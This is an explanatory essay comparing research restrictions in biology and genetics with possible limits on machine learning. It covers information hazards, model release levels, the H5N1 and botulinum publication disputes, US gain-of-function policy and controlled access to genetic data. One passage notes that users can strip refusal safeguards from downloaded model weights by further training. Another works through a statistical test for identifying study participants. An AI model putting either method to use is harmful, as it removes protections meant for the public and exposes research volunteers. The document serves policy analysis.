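# Should machine learning research be restricted like genetics and biology?

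## What is dual-use research, and what can be restricted?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs by training them on examples instead of writing out their rules. Its researchers are unusually open with their work. They typically post papers on a public preprint server (a website for papers not yet peer reviewed), where anyone can read them for free, and they often release the code too. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes openness as a strong norm of the field. It cites researchers' protests against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that charges for access, and leading conferences that had begun to demand code and datasets along with papers.

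Biologists also publish most of their results, but with exceptions. Editors and officials have occasionally withheld details of work on dangerous pathogens, and scientists who want individual volunteers' DNA records must usually apply for them and promise not to share them. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) notes that computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics have long debated limits on publication, and argues that machine learning should do the same. Whether machine learning should adopt biology's rules depends on what makes a result dangerous, what researchers would release, and whom a restriction would protect.

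### Dual use, research of concern and information hazards

The phrase "dual use" causes some confusion because it has an older meaning. In export law, it refers to the interplay of civil and military uses, as *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) points out. Biologists use it for the risk of misuse. The US research oversight policy (United States Government, 2024) defines dual-use research as work done for legitimate purposes whose results "can be utilized for benevolent or harmful purposes". For example, locksmiths and burglars could both learn from a study of why common door locks fail.

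That definition covers far more science than any committee could review, so US policy for years used a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). In 2012 the government defined DURC as life-science research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to yield something a person could "directly" misapply, posing a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2024 version replaced "directly" with a more exact test, that the result could do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". It also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if specialists would expect it with more than trivial likelihood, even if they were not confident of it. Outcomes they consider possible but highly unlikely do not count.

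So the definition depends on how much more work someone would need to do to cause harm with the result, and on how large the harm would be. In the lock analogy, the counterpart of DURC would be a study that printed the pattern of a master key to most front doors in a city, because a burglar would have almost nothing left to work out. US policy has used a different category since July 2026, but comparisons with machine learning still usually start from the idea behind DURC.

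Machine learning easily fits the broad definition of dual-use research but fits the narrow one poorly. A method that helps a program write fluent customer emails also helps it write fluent scam emails, and its inventor may have intended neither. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in research on human language, reviews earlier work on how hard it is for researchers to identify harmful uses in advance, since most machine learning is general-purpose. That work favoured rules against misuse over bans on whole lines of research.

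An information hazard is a related but broader idea, because it need not involve research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", and most later writers use this definition. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home.

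Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types matter for publication. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, because showing that something can work may prompt a capable rival to repeat it. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at facts that are already public, because an attacker with many options gains from learning which ones experts fear most. Cutting the data from a paper addresses only the data hazard. Secrecy is also risky, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is worth pursuing. Bostrom does not estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

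### What each field can release

A machine learning project can release its ideas, paper, code, training data and trained model separately. It can also let people use the model without releasing it. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. If anyone can download the weights, the model is called an *open-weight model*. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let people send requests through an interface that returns only the model's answers.

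A biology project can release a finding, a laboratory method, a genetic sequence, a physical sample, or records about individual people. The table shows who each item helps and whether the person who released it can take it back.

| Field | Item | Whom it helps | Can the releaser undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Idea | Anyone with the skill to build on it | No |
| | Paper | Trained researchers | No; copies outlast a withdrawal |
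| | Code | Programmers, who no longer have to write it | No, once others have copied it |
| | Training data | Developers of new models, and people checking what a model learned from | No, once others have copied it |
| | Weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can run and alter the model without training it | No, once others have copied them |
| | Use through an interface | Any user, within the provider's limits | Largely; the provider can end access, but users keep the answers they have |
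| Biology | Finding | Specialists, who learn what is possible | No |
| | Method | Laboratory staff, especially less experienced ones | No |
| | Sequence | Designers of vaccines and tests, and anyone equipped to make DNA | No, once others have copied it |
| | Physical sample | Laboratories equipped to handle it | In part; recipients can return or destroy it, but may have grown more |
| | Individual-level data | Researchers studying disease, and anyone trying to identify a participant | In part, if users have agreed to delete it; not after open release |

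Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), "open source" in AI usually covers the last two. A fully open release includes the source code, weights, training data and documentation, while a downloadable model often comes with its weights but little information about its training data. The risks and benefits of a release depend on which combination of these components is made available.

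Machine learning is also less open than its reputation suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always published a system others could run, and that many papers left out models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons were mostly practical or commercial. They suggest describing any release by what is released, when, and to whom. For example, a laboratory could publish a paper today, give the code to a few security specialists next month, and withhold the weights.

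Weights deserve the most attention because they are a working tool. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warn in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that detailed laboratory protocols can reduce the hands-on skill a procedure demands. A reader of such a protocol still needs a laboratory and materials, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only computers. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can get round such safeguards in a downloaded model, for instance by training it further, and that no one can recall the model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Withholding weights may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by only months.

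### Where a restriction can act

Research can be restricted at five points: when it is funded, while it is being done, when it is published, when others request the data, and when people use the results. *Restricted access* means any rule that keeps a result, dataset or model from the general public, so it covers the last three. Rules at the first two points can prevent the result from being produced.

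US biology policy now restricts research mainly through funding. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in listed ways. It strongly encouraged institutions without federal funding to apply equivalent oversight, but did not require it. The ban does not cover purely computational research, such as training models, unless a country, institution or person on an official list of concern takes part.

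Once the work is under way, reviewers can ask for a safer version. The US policy of 2012 listed possible measures, roughly from mild to severe. Officials could have the experiment redesigned, add laboratory safeguards, or check whether existing medicines would work against the agent being studied. They could decide how, when and how widely the researchers would share the results. If these measures were not enough, officials could request voluntary cuts to the paper, classify the research as secret, or end its funding.

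Publication is the most visible point at which research can be restricted, and perhaps the easiest to get around. Journals have sometimes withheld details. Smith and Sandbrink describe a 2014 case in which editors, authors and US agencies conferred over two manuscripts about a newly found botulinum toxin, and the papers appeared with information removed. But a journal can't hold back what its authors have posted elsewhere. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. They also read the public policies of three large servers. The two for biology and medicine mentioned biosecurity or dual-use risks. The third, arXiv, which hosts much of machine learning's output and some quantitative biology, described its moderation without mentioning safety, security or dual use. They knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after a biology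 server had declined it over public health concerns.

Authors can also publish a paper but withhold its code, data or protocols. These increasingly sit in separate repositories, so each can have its own rules. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends platforms with several tiers of access for high-risk datasets, which would admit genuine researchers and record what they do. Smith and Sandbrink describe a stricter arrangement, in which outside researchers send in their analysis code and receive the results without seeing the data.

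The last point at which restrictions can apply is when people use a model. A company that runs its model behind an interface can screen users, refuse requests and close accounts. Smith and Sandbrink cite OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a precedent, since the company limited access at first while it assessed the risks. Under this approach, called *managed access*, vetted users work with a model, a tool or a sensitive file under set conditions. A company can no longer control access to a model this way once the weights are public.

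Smith and Sandbrink favour early intervention because it may work better than suppressing a dangerous insight after the fact. That seems right for pathogen experiments, because the proposal already specifies the organism and the intended change. Whittlestone and Ovadya see some promise in early review for AI too, partly because it would threaten openness less than censoring finished papers. They concede that it is hard when the project aims at a general capability. Machine learning researchers would have to make a forecast when they have the least evidence to base one on.

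### Preventing misuse and protecting participants

Restrictions in the life sciences serve two purposes, and the phrase "like genetics and biology" doesn't distinguish between them. Rules on pathogen research are meant to protect the public from misuse. Rules on human genetic data mainly protect the volunteers who provided the data, who could be harmed if someone identified them or used their records in ways they had not agreed to. Genetics protects these volunteers through *controlled access*, under which only researchers with approved applications receive the data.

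In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, proposed to require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including genomic data, health records and images of the face (NIH, 2025). The proposal is meant to protect the people whose data is shared. It exempts research that involves only non-human data, so it would not cover a virus's genome, however dangerous the virus. Institutions could still share the listed data openly if participants explicitly consented to that and the institution judged the risk to be very low. No group of volunteers could give such consent for a pathogen's data, because everyone is at risk.

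Removing names and other identifiers reduces the risk to privacy but not the risk of misuse. A geneticist with access to confidential records can normally publish a conclusion, such as that a gene variant raises the risk of a disease, because it doesn't expose any individual volunteer. In pathogen research, the conclusion itself may be dangerous to publish because someone could use it to cause harm.

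The same access controls can still serve both to protect privacy and to prevent misuse, which helps to explain why people confuse the two purposes. Smith and Sandbrink propose that biologists store risky datasets in repositories modelled on those for patient records. One of their examples is the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of family doctors' records, which screens applicants and reviews their study plans. Repositories for risky biological data could use the same controls, but their committees would need to judge what applicants could make with the data rather than whether they would keep records confidential. The purposes also sometimes overlap. NIH already refuses controlled-access data to institutions in "countries of concern", and it cites national security as well as privacy for its proposed rules.

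Someone who argues that machine learning should be restricted "like genetics" may therefore mean either of two things. If the comparison is to pathogen research, they mean that some methods, code or weights are too dangerous to publish, regardless of whose data went into them. If the comparison is to human genetics, they mean only that systems built on personal data should be restricted, and some already are. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers who train a generative model on controlled-access human genomes may share its weights only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep them after the project closes, because the model might disclose the data. The rule would not cover a model trained the same way on openly shared data, even if it were far more capable.

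## How does biology decide which pathogen research to hold back?

Biologists have debated dangerous research since the 1970s. At first they asked which experiments they could do safely. Officials and editors began to consider withholding finished results only after 2001, and they have rarely withheld any.

### From Asilomar to the 1918 flu virus

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked other scientists to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but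 that a few of the most hazardous experiments should wait. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would replace those guidelines and cover all biohazards.

At Asilomar, often cited as the moment when biology accepted restrictions, the participants limited what laboratories did because they were worried about accidents. They did not restrict publication, and journalists attended the meeting. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

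Misuse became a more urgent concern in 2001, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores to US journalists and politicians. In 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists accepted, in a joint statement on security, that an editor might occasionally judge that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and should then ask for changes or decline to publish it.

A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a fuller system in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more transmissible or help it evade detection. The committee wanted reviewers to examine such experiments before they started, but left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also recommended a national advisory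 board, which the US government set up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces later policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) to the Fink report through this board.

The NSABB reviewed its first prominent case in 2005, when two teams were about to publish work on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. One paper completed the virus's genetic sequence, and the other studied the virus itself, which scientists had reconstructed. Health officials asked the board to review the work shortly before publication. It unanimously supported publishing, and the papers appeared that October in *Nature* and *Science*. The reviewers had no power to stop them, and Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published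 even if the board had objected.

### The H5N1 dispute

The case that shaped later policy began in the autumn of 2011. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had NIH funding, and each reported a modified H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how flu spreads among people.

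H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person, and scientists were unsure whether it ever could. The two papers gave evidence that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, which mattered to anyone planning for a pandemic. They also contained details that might help someone make such a virus.

US officials asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, mainly because they thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.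 In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain the data hazard while accepting the idea hazard, which was that everyone would learn the virus could adapt in this way. The board wanted public health agencies to know this, and in any case Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

The board could not enforce its advice because it had no legal authority over the articles (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Under a 1985 presidential directive, US agencies do not restrict the results of basic research unless they classify it, and they had not classified these studies. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was also no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on dual-use grounds after researchers had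 submitted them.

In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses that the two groups had already made. They defended their research as safe and important, but acknowledged the public debate and said they wanted time to find solutions. They extended the pause several times and ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had adequate rules. Like the Asilomar participants, they had agreed to restrict experiments, but the moratorium did not settle what to do with the papers.

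Opinion outside the United States was moving towards publication. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva at which the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the meeting resulted in a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the NSABB to review the papers again, in revised form.

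The board met on March 29 and 30, and this time it also received new epidemiological information and a classified security briefing. Members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons.

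The majority no longer thought the papers would help someone do harm in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought knowing the mutations might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in birds and other animals. They feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information useful for public health, and would cooperate less on flu.

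Unlike the majority, the six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed viruses that spread through the air and were about as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and a list of laboratory mutations could then distract the people monitoring them. Existing surveillance, they added, could not spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. The vote therefore depended partly on a factual question that 18 experts, with the same manuscript and briefings, could not agree on. A journal editor with two or three ordinary reviewers would be less able to settle it.

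The reversal also had a practical cause. The board had originally planned for a redacted paper to be published. To still protect the public, someone would have had to decide which health officials and scientists should get the missing details, and send them out. "They found out they couldn't make redaction work," the board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths*, because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the job. The majority and the minority both called for such a mechanism. It is hard to tell how much this problem mattered compared with the new evidence.

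In April, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, accepted the board's new advice, *The Scientist* reported. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export of sensitive knowledge, so he needed a licence to send the revised version to *Science*. He received the licence that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The best-known attempt to restrict biology papers thus delayed two of them by about half a year, and both appeared with their methods.

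### The botulinum sequence

Scientists did withhold a result the following year, in the case that Smith and Sandbrink describe. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers online by researchers at the California Department of Public Health and their colleagues, who had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, but the researchers believed the existing ones would not work well against the new type. The papers left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which the researchers planned to release once a treatment was available.

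Other laboratories, including federal ones, later studied the toxin and concluded that it was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. This removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence was public by early 2015.

The arrangement had a clear advantage over the NSABB's first proposal for H5N1, because the authors had named the condition on which they would release the data. They could also tell doctors about the toxin without revealing the sequence. But the decision to withhold the sequence was based on an early claim about treatment that turned out to be wrong. Fewer people can check such a claim when its authors hold back the data, so such a restriction may last longer than it should.

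### US rules from 2012 to 2024

The NSABB proposed a general system for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, but it was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, the same week as the board's reversal. Federal agencies had to look for projects that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and that experts could reasonably expect to produce any of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility. They then had to decide whether each of these projects was DURC. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own duties. Epstein notes that the 2012 rules would have caught both H5N1 studies when they were first proposed.

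In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for funding work that would make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The first condition, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could evolve naturally. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, research on how to counter it has little benefit, and the research itself is the only likely source of an outbreak. Researchers also had to expect to share their results broadly. Officials therefore used early review partly to keep publication open, preferring not to fund work whose results would be too dangerous to share.

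The next change came after US government laboratories reported several safety lapses in 2014, including live anthrax in shipments that should have contained only dead bacteria. None of the lapses involved enhanced pandemic viruses, but that October the White House paused funding for research that experts could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

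The health department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review process known as P3CO. The new rules covered any project likely to create a pathogen that was highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whichever organism the researchers started from. The government also changed the condition on sharing, and now expected researchers to communicate results "responsibly", which left room for withholding some of them.

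According to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four projects under P3CO in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. But in a separate survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens P3CO covers. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein doesn't find that reassuring, nor the other explanation, which is that the review missed most of the work it was meant to cover.

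The phrase "gain of function" caused part of the trouble. To a biologist it can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and many such changes are harmless. In political debate it came to mean experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Epstein blames this ambiguity for a 2021 Senate argument between Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci over NIH-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. Paul used the phrase for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required a P3CO review.

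In May 2024 the government combined the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy, to take effect a year later. Gillum and colleagues discussed it with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff at a workshop that October. The participants supported its aims but found the wording ambiguous and the federal guidance inadequate, and some said they did not know how to apply it. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

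### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government dated the new policy July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. It replaces the DURC and P3CO rules. Its funding ban covers dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which officials define by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect
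- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first five closely resemble items on the Fink report's 2004 list. The last would probably prevent researchers from getting federal money to reconstruct the 1918 virus today.

A project is DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard, so reviewers may count the danger of the knowledge as well as the danger of an escape. The definition now covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, including to crops and livestock, rather than being tied to a list of pathogens.

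The policy also has a second category, potential DGOF, for research that could lead to one of the outcomes but may not. Agencies can still fund this work after a review. A project would go through these steps:

1. Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and the institution's review body carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
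2. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. The review body must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents.
3. The funding agency checks the attestation. If it is considering a potential DGOF project, it obtains a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to keep the project from becoming DGOF.
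4. A single independent board for the whole government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable. Officials can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's review body checks it at least once a year. Should the work appear to be turning into DGOF, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

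The first step is the weak point, because a project that its lead scientist wrongly declares harmless may never reach the board. Funding agencies must look for such mistakes, and the board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to fraud claims.

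Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also screen their privately funded research and report any actual or potential DGOF work each year. But the ban applies only to federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that private organisations do about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation.

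The government put little direct pressure on journals. In the policy's paragraph on publication, officials suggest that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and that editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify the research in their cover letters, the authors must also describe their precautions, any conditions their funder placed on sharing information, and the status of the institutional review. Journals that don't ask have no new duty. The government adds on its page about the policy that it does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish.

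Other parts of the policy could affect publication more. The risk plan for a potential DGOF project can include warning a journal before submission and other limits on sharing information. Once an agency makes the plan a condition of the grant, a scientist who ignores it risks losing the money. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of life-science research. Officials do not explain how to identify such information, so a cautious university might apply the rule to a paper's methods while another applies it only to laboratory security plans.

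The exemption for purely computational, or *in silico*, research covers even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a listed country, or a listed institution or person working outside the United States. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. For now, US officials have left the publication of designs and models to other rules. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that the White House will also convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

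Much of this system was not yet in place in early December 2026. The policy gave agencies until October 18 to create the independent board, until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, and until January 16, 2027 to complete their own implementation guidance. Neither the board nor NIH's guidance appears to have been announced. Until both exist, projects that NIH has flagged as potential DGOF remain on hold, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews, and even some who favour tighter rules fear that its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

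### How often journals withhold results

Journals appear, from the available figures, to withhold research for security reasons very rarely. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, began screening manuscripts after the 2001 attacks. In 2002 it received about 14,000. Its editors specially checked roughly 300 that dealt with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins, and referred two to the society's publications board for further discussion.

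Most journals have had no such system. *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (Resnik, Barner and Dinse, 2011) surveyed editors at 155 journals. Fewer than one in ten journals had a written policy on dual-use research, and only about 6% of the editors recalled reviewing any in the previous five years. Fewer than half of the editors approached replied. Many biomedical journals publish nothing on pathogens, so the survey represents the whole field better than it represents virology. The figures also predate the H5N1 dispute, which may have made editors more alert.

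Low numbers do not prove that dangerous papers are rare. Editors can miss risks they aren't trained to recognise, and authors may leave out sensitive details before anyone asks. Some projects also never reach a journal because a funder rejected them or had them redesigned. The P3CO record suggests that funders did this to only a few projects, at least in the most dangerous category of work.

The strictest legal controls in biology apply to materials. US laboratories must register with the government before they can hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they are subject to inspection, whoever funds the research. Funding rules are the next strictest, and since July 2026 they have included an outright ban. Publication is the least restricted stage. Editors can refuse a dangerous paper, but in the two best-known disputes, the full H5N1 papers were published after about half a year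 and the botulinum sequence became public within about 15 months. Few people may handle the most dangerous pathogens, but anyone can read nearly all of the research those people publish.

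## How does genetics control access to human genetic data?

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who already has a person's genetic profile can work out from a study's pooled statistics whether that person took part. If the study compared patients with healthy people, the same test can show which group the person was in, and so whether they had the disease. Geneticists had previously thought they could safely publish such statistics as long as they kept each volunteer's own record private.

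### How pooled statistics can identify a participant

The test relies on genetic markers, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. To find genes linked to a disease, researchers check hundreds of thousands of markers and compare how common each version is in patients and in healthy people. Researchers used to post these frequencies online for many studies.

Everyone has two copies of most markers, so the frequency of a given version in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. For each marker, Homer and colleagues compared that figure with the frequency in the study group and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

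D = |person − population| − |person − study group|

D is positive if the person's frequency is closer to the study group's than to the population's. Suppose a person has two copies of one version of a marker, so their frequency is 1. If that version has a frequency of 0.30 in the population and 0.31 in the study group, D is 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01. One marker is almost no evidence that the person took part, because any two groups differ a little by chance. But a participant's own DNA moves the group's frequencies slightly closer to theirs across all the markers, so their average D should be above zero. For anyone else of the same ancestry, the average should be close to zero.

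To judge whether an average is too high to be chance, the researchers calculated a test statistic:

T = mean(D) ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √number of markers)

In an invented example, the mean is 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.05 and there are 50,000 markers. The square root of 50,000 is about 224, so the part in brackets is about 0.00022 and T is about 4.5. If the markers were independent, a person who was not in the study would score that high only about four times in a million. The test depends on adding up many weak clues, so with the same mean and standard deviation but only 500 markers, T would be about 0.45, which chance alone would exceed about a third of the time.

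Homer and colleagues wrote mainly for forensic scientists, who might want to find one suspect's DNA in a sample left by many people. They made eight mixtures of DNA from known individuals, several with more than 200 contributors. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors they tested, with no false positives, even when each supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. They did as well with 50,000 markers as with about 500,000. A mother's or father's DNA was also enough to detect their child in a mixture.

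The test requires a reference population that matches the ancestry of the study group, because differences in ancestry can look like participation. The attacker also needs the person's own genetic profile, with at least 10,000 markers, as NIH (2008) stressed in an August fact sheet. NIH added that few people outside research had the technology to produce such a profile, and that it knew of no one who had used the method against its data. Consumer DNA tests have since made such profiles common.

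### Why NIH closed its open statistics and later reopened most of them

Genetics had a strong tradition of openness before it began controlling access to human data. According to *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, the US agencies behind the Human Genome Project, which produced the first reference sequence of human DNA, called in 1991 for the rapid public release of its data. Researchers protected volunteers by removing names and other identifying details from the data they shared. In 2004 a research team showed that as few as 30 to 80 genetic markers could single out one individual, so a DNA record could identify its owner even with the name removed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) in 2006 to hold genetic data alongside traits such as height or illness. Researchers had to apply for individual records, but anyone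 could download the pooled statistics.

On August 25, 2008, four days before the paper by Homer and colleagues appeared, NIH moved the pooled statistics behind the same application process. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also took theirs offline. This hindered research, because journals had asked for the statistics so that others could check the work, and researchers combined them to find disease genes faster. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) says in its introduction that geneticists and ethicists disagreed widely about whether the withdrawal was right. In 2012, NIH made access easier by putting many of the datasets into its *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*, which researchers could obtain with a single request.

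In November 2018 NIH reopened the statistics for most studies. Green and a co-author gave two reasons in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018). First, NIH knew of no one who had matched a person to a study this way, except researchers demonstrating that it was possible. Second, scientists had kept publishing pooled results throughout the ten-year restriction, and some had built popular public databases of them. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since anyone who secretly identified a participant would have little reason to report it. But the second suggests that the restriction had given limited protection, because an attacker could have used similar statistics from those papers and databases.

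NIH kept an exception for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or of rare or stigmatised traits. The institution that submits the data decides whether a study qualifies. NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource* gives both individual privacy and potential harm to a group as reasons to keep access controlled. *Potential risks and solutions for sharing genome summary data from African populations* points out that NIH based the change on consultations in the United States, although the change also applies to NIH-funded research in Africa.

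### An application to dbGaP

NIH has never made the individual-level records public. Its main rules for them are in the Genomic Data Sharing Policy of 2014, which replaced a narrower policy from 2007. Before a university submits data, it writes a short statement of any limits that the participants' consent forms place on how the data can be used, as NIH's *Points to Consider in Developing Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2016) explains. Some participants may have agreed only to research on one disease, for example, or only to non-commercial research.

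A professor who wants to study the genetics of heart disease can first search dbGaP's public pages, which describe each study's design and files so that researchers can tell whether the data would help, according to NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026). She then describes her planned research in an application. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires her to be a permanent employee of her institution at roughly professor level, with responsibility for staff and trainees. Her graduate students can't apply, but they can work with the data under her supervision. An official at her university must co-sign the application, which makes the university responsible too.

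A data access committee at NIH then reviews it. A committee may serve one NIH institute, several institutes, or one large project, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas. The members mainly check that the plan follows NIH policy and fits the consent limits on each dataset. They can ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if they are concerned about harm to a group, such as stigma. The most common reasons for rejection are a missing or inadequate ethics approval, a plan that conflicts with the consent limits, and mistakes about personnel, such as naming a collaborator from another institution. The professor can correct the problem and apply again.

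She must also sign a data use agreement, promising among other things not to share the data outside the approved group and to report any security breach. Since January 25, 2025, she has had to attest that her university's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2024), written for an association of research institutions, warned that this standard was much stricter than the old guidance and that compliance could be expensive. NIH refused to delay the requirement, but it accepts a university that has identified its security gaps and has a plan to fix them.

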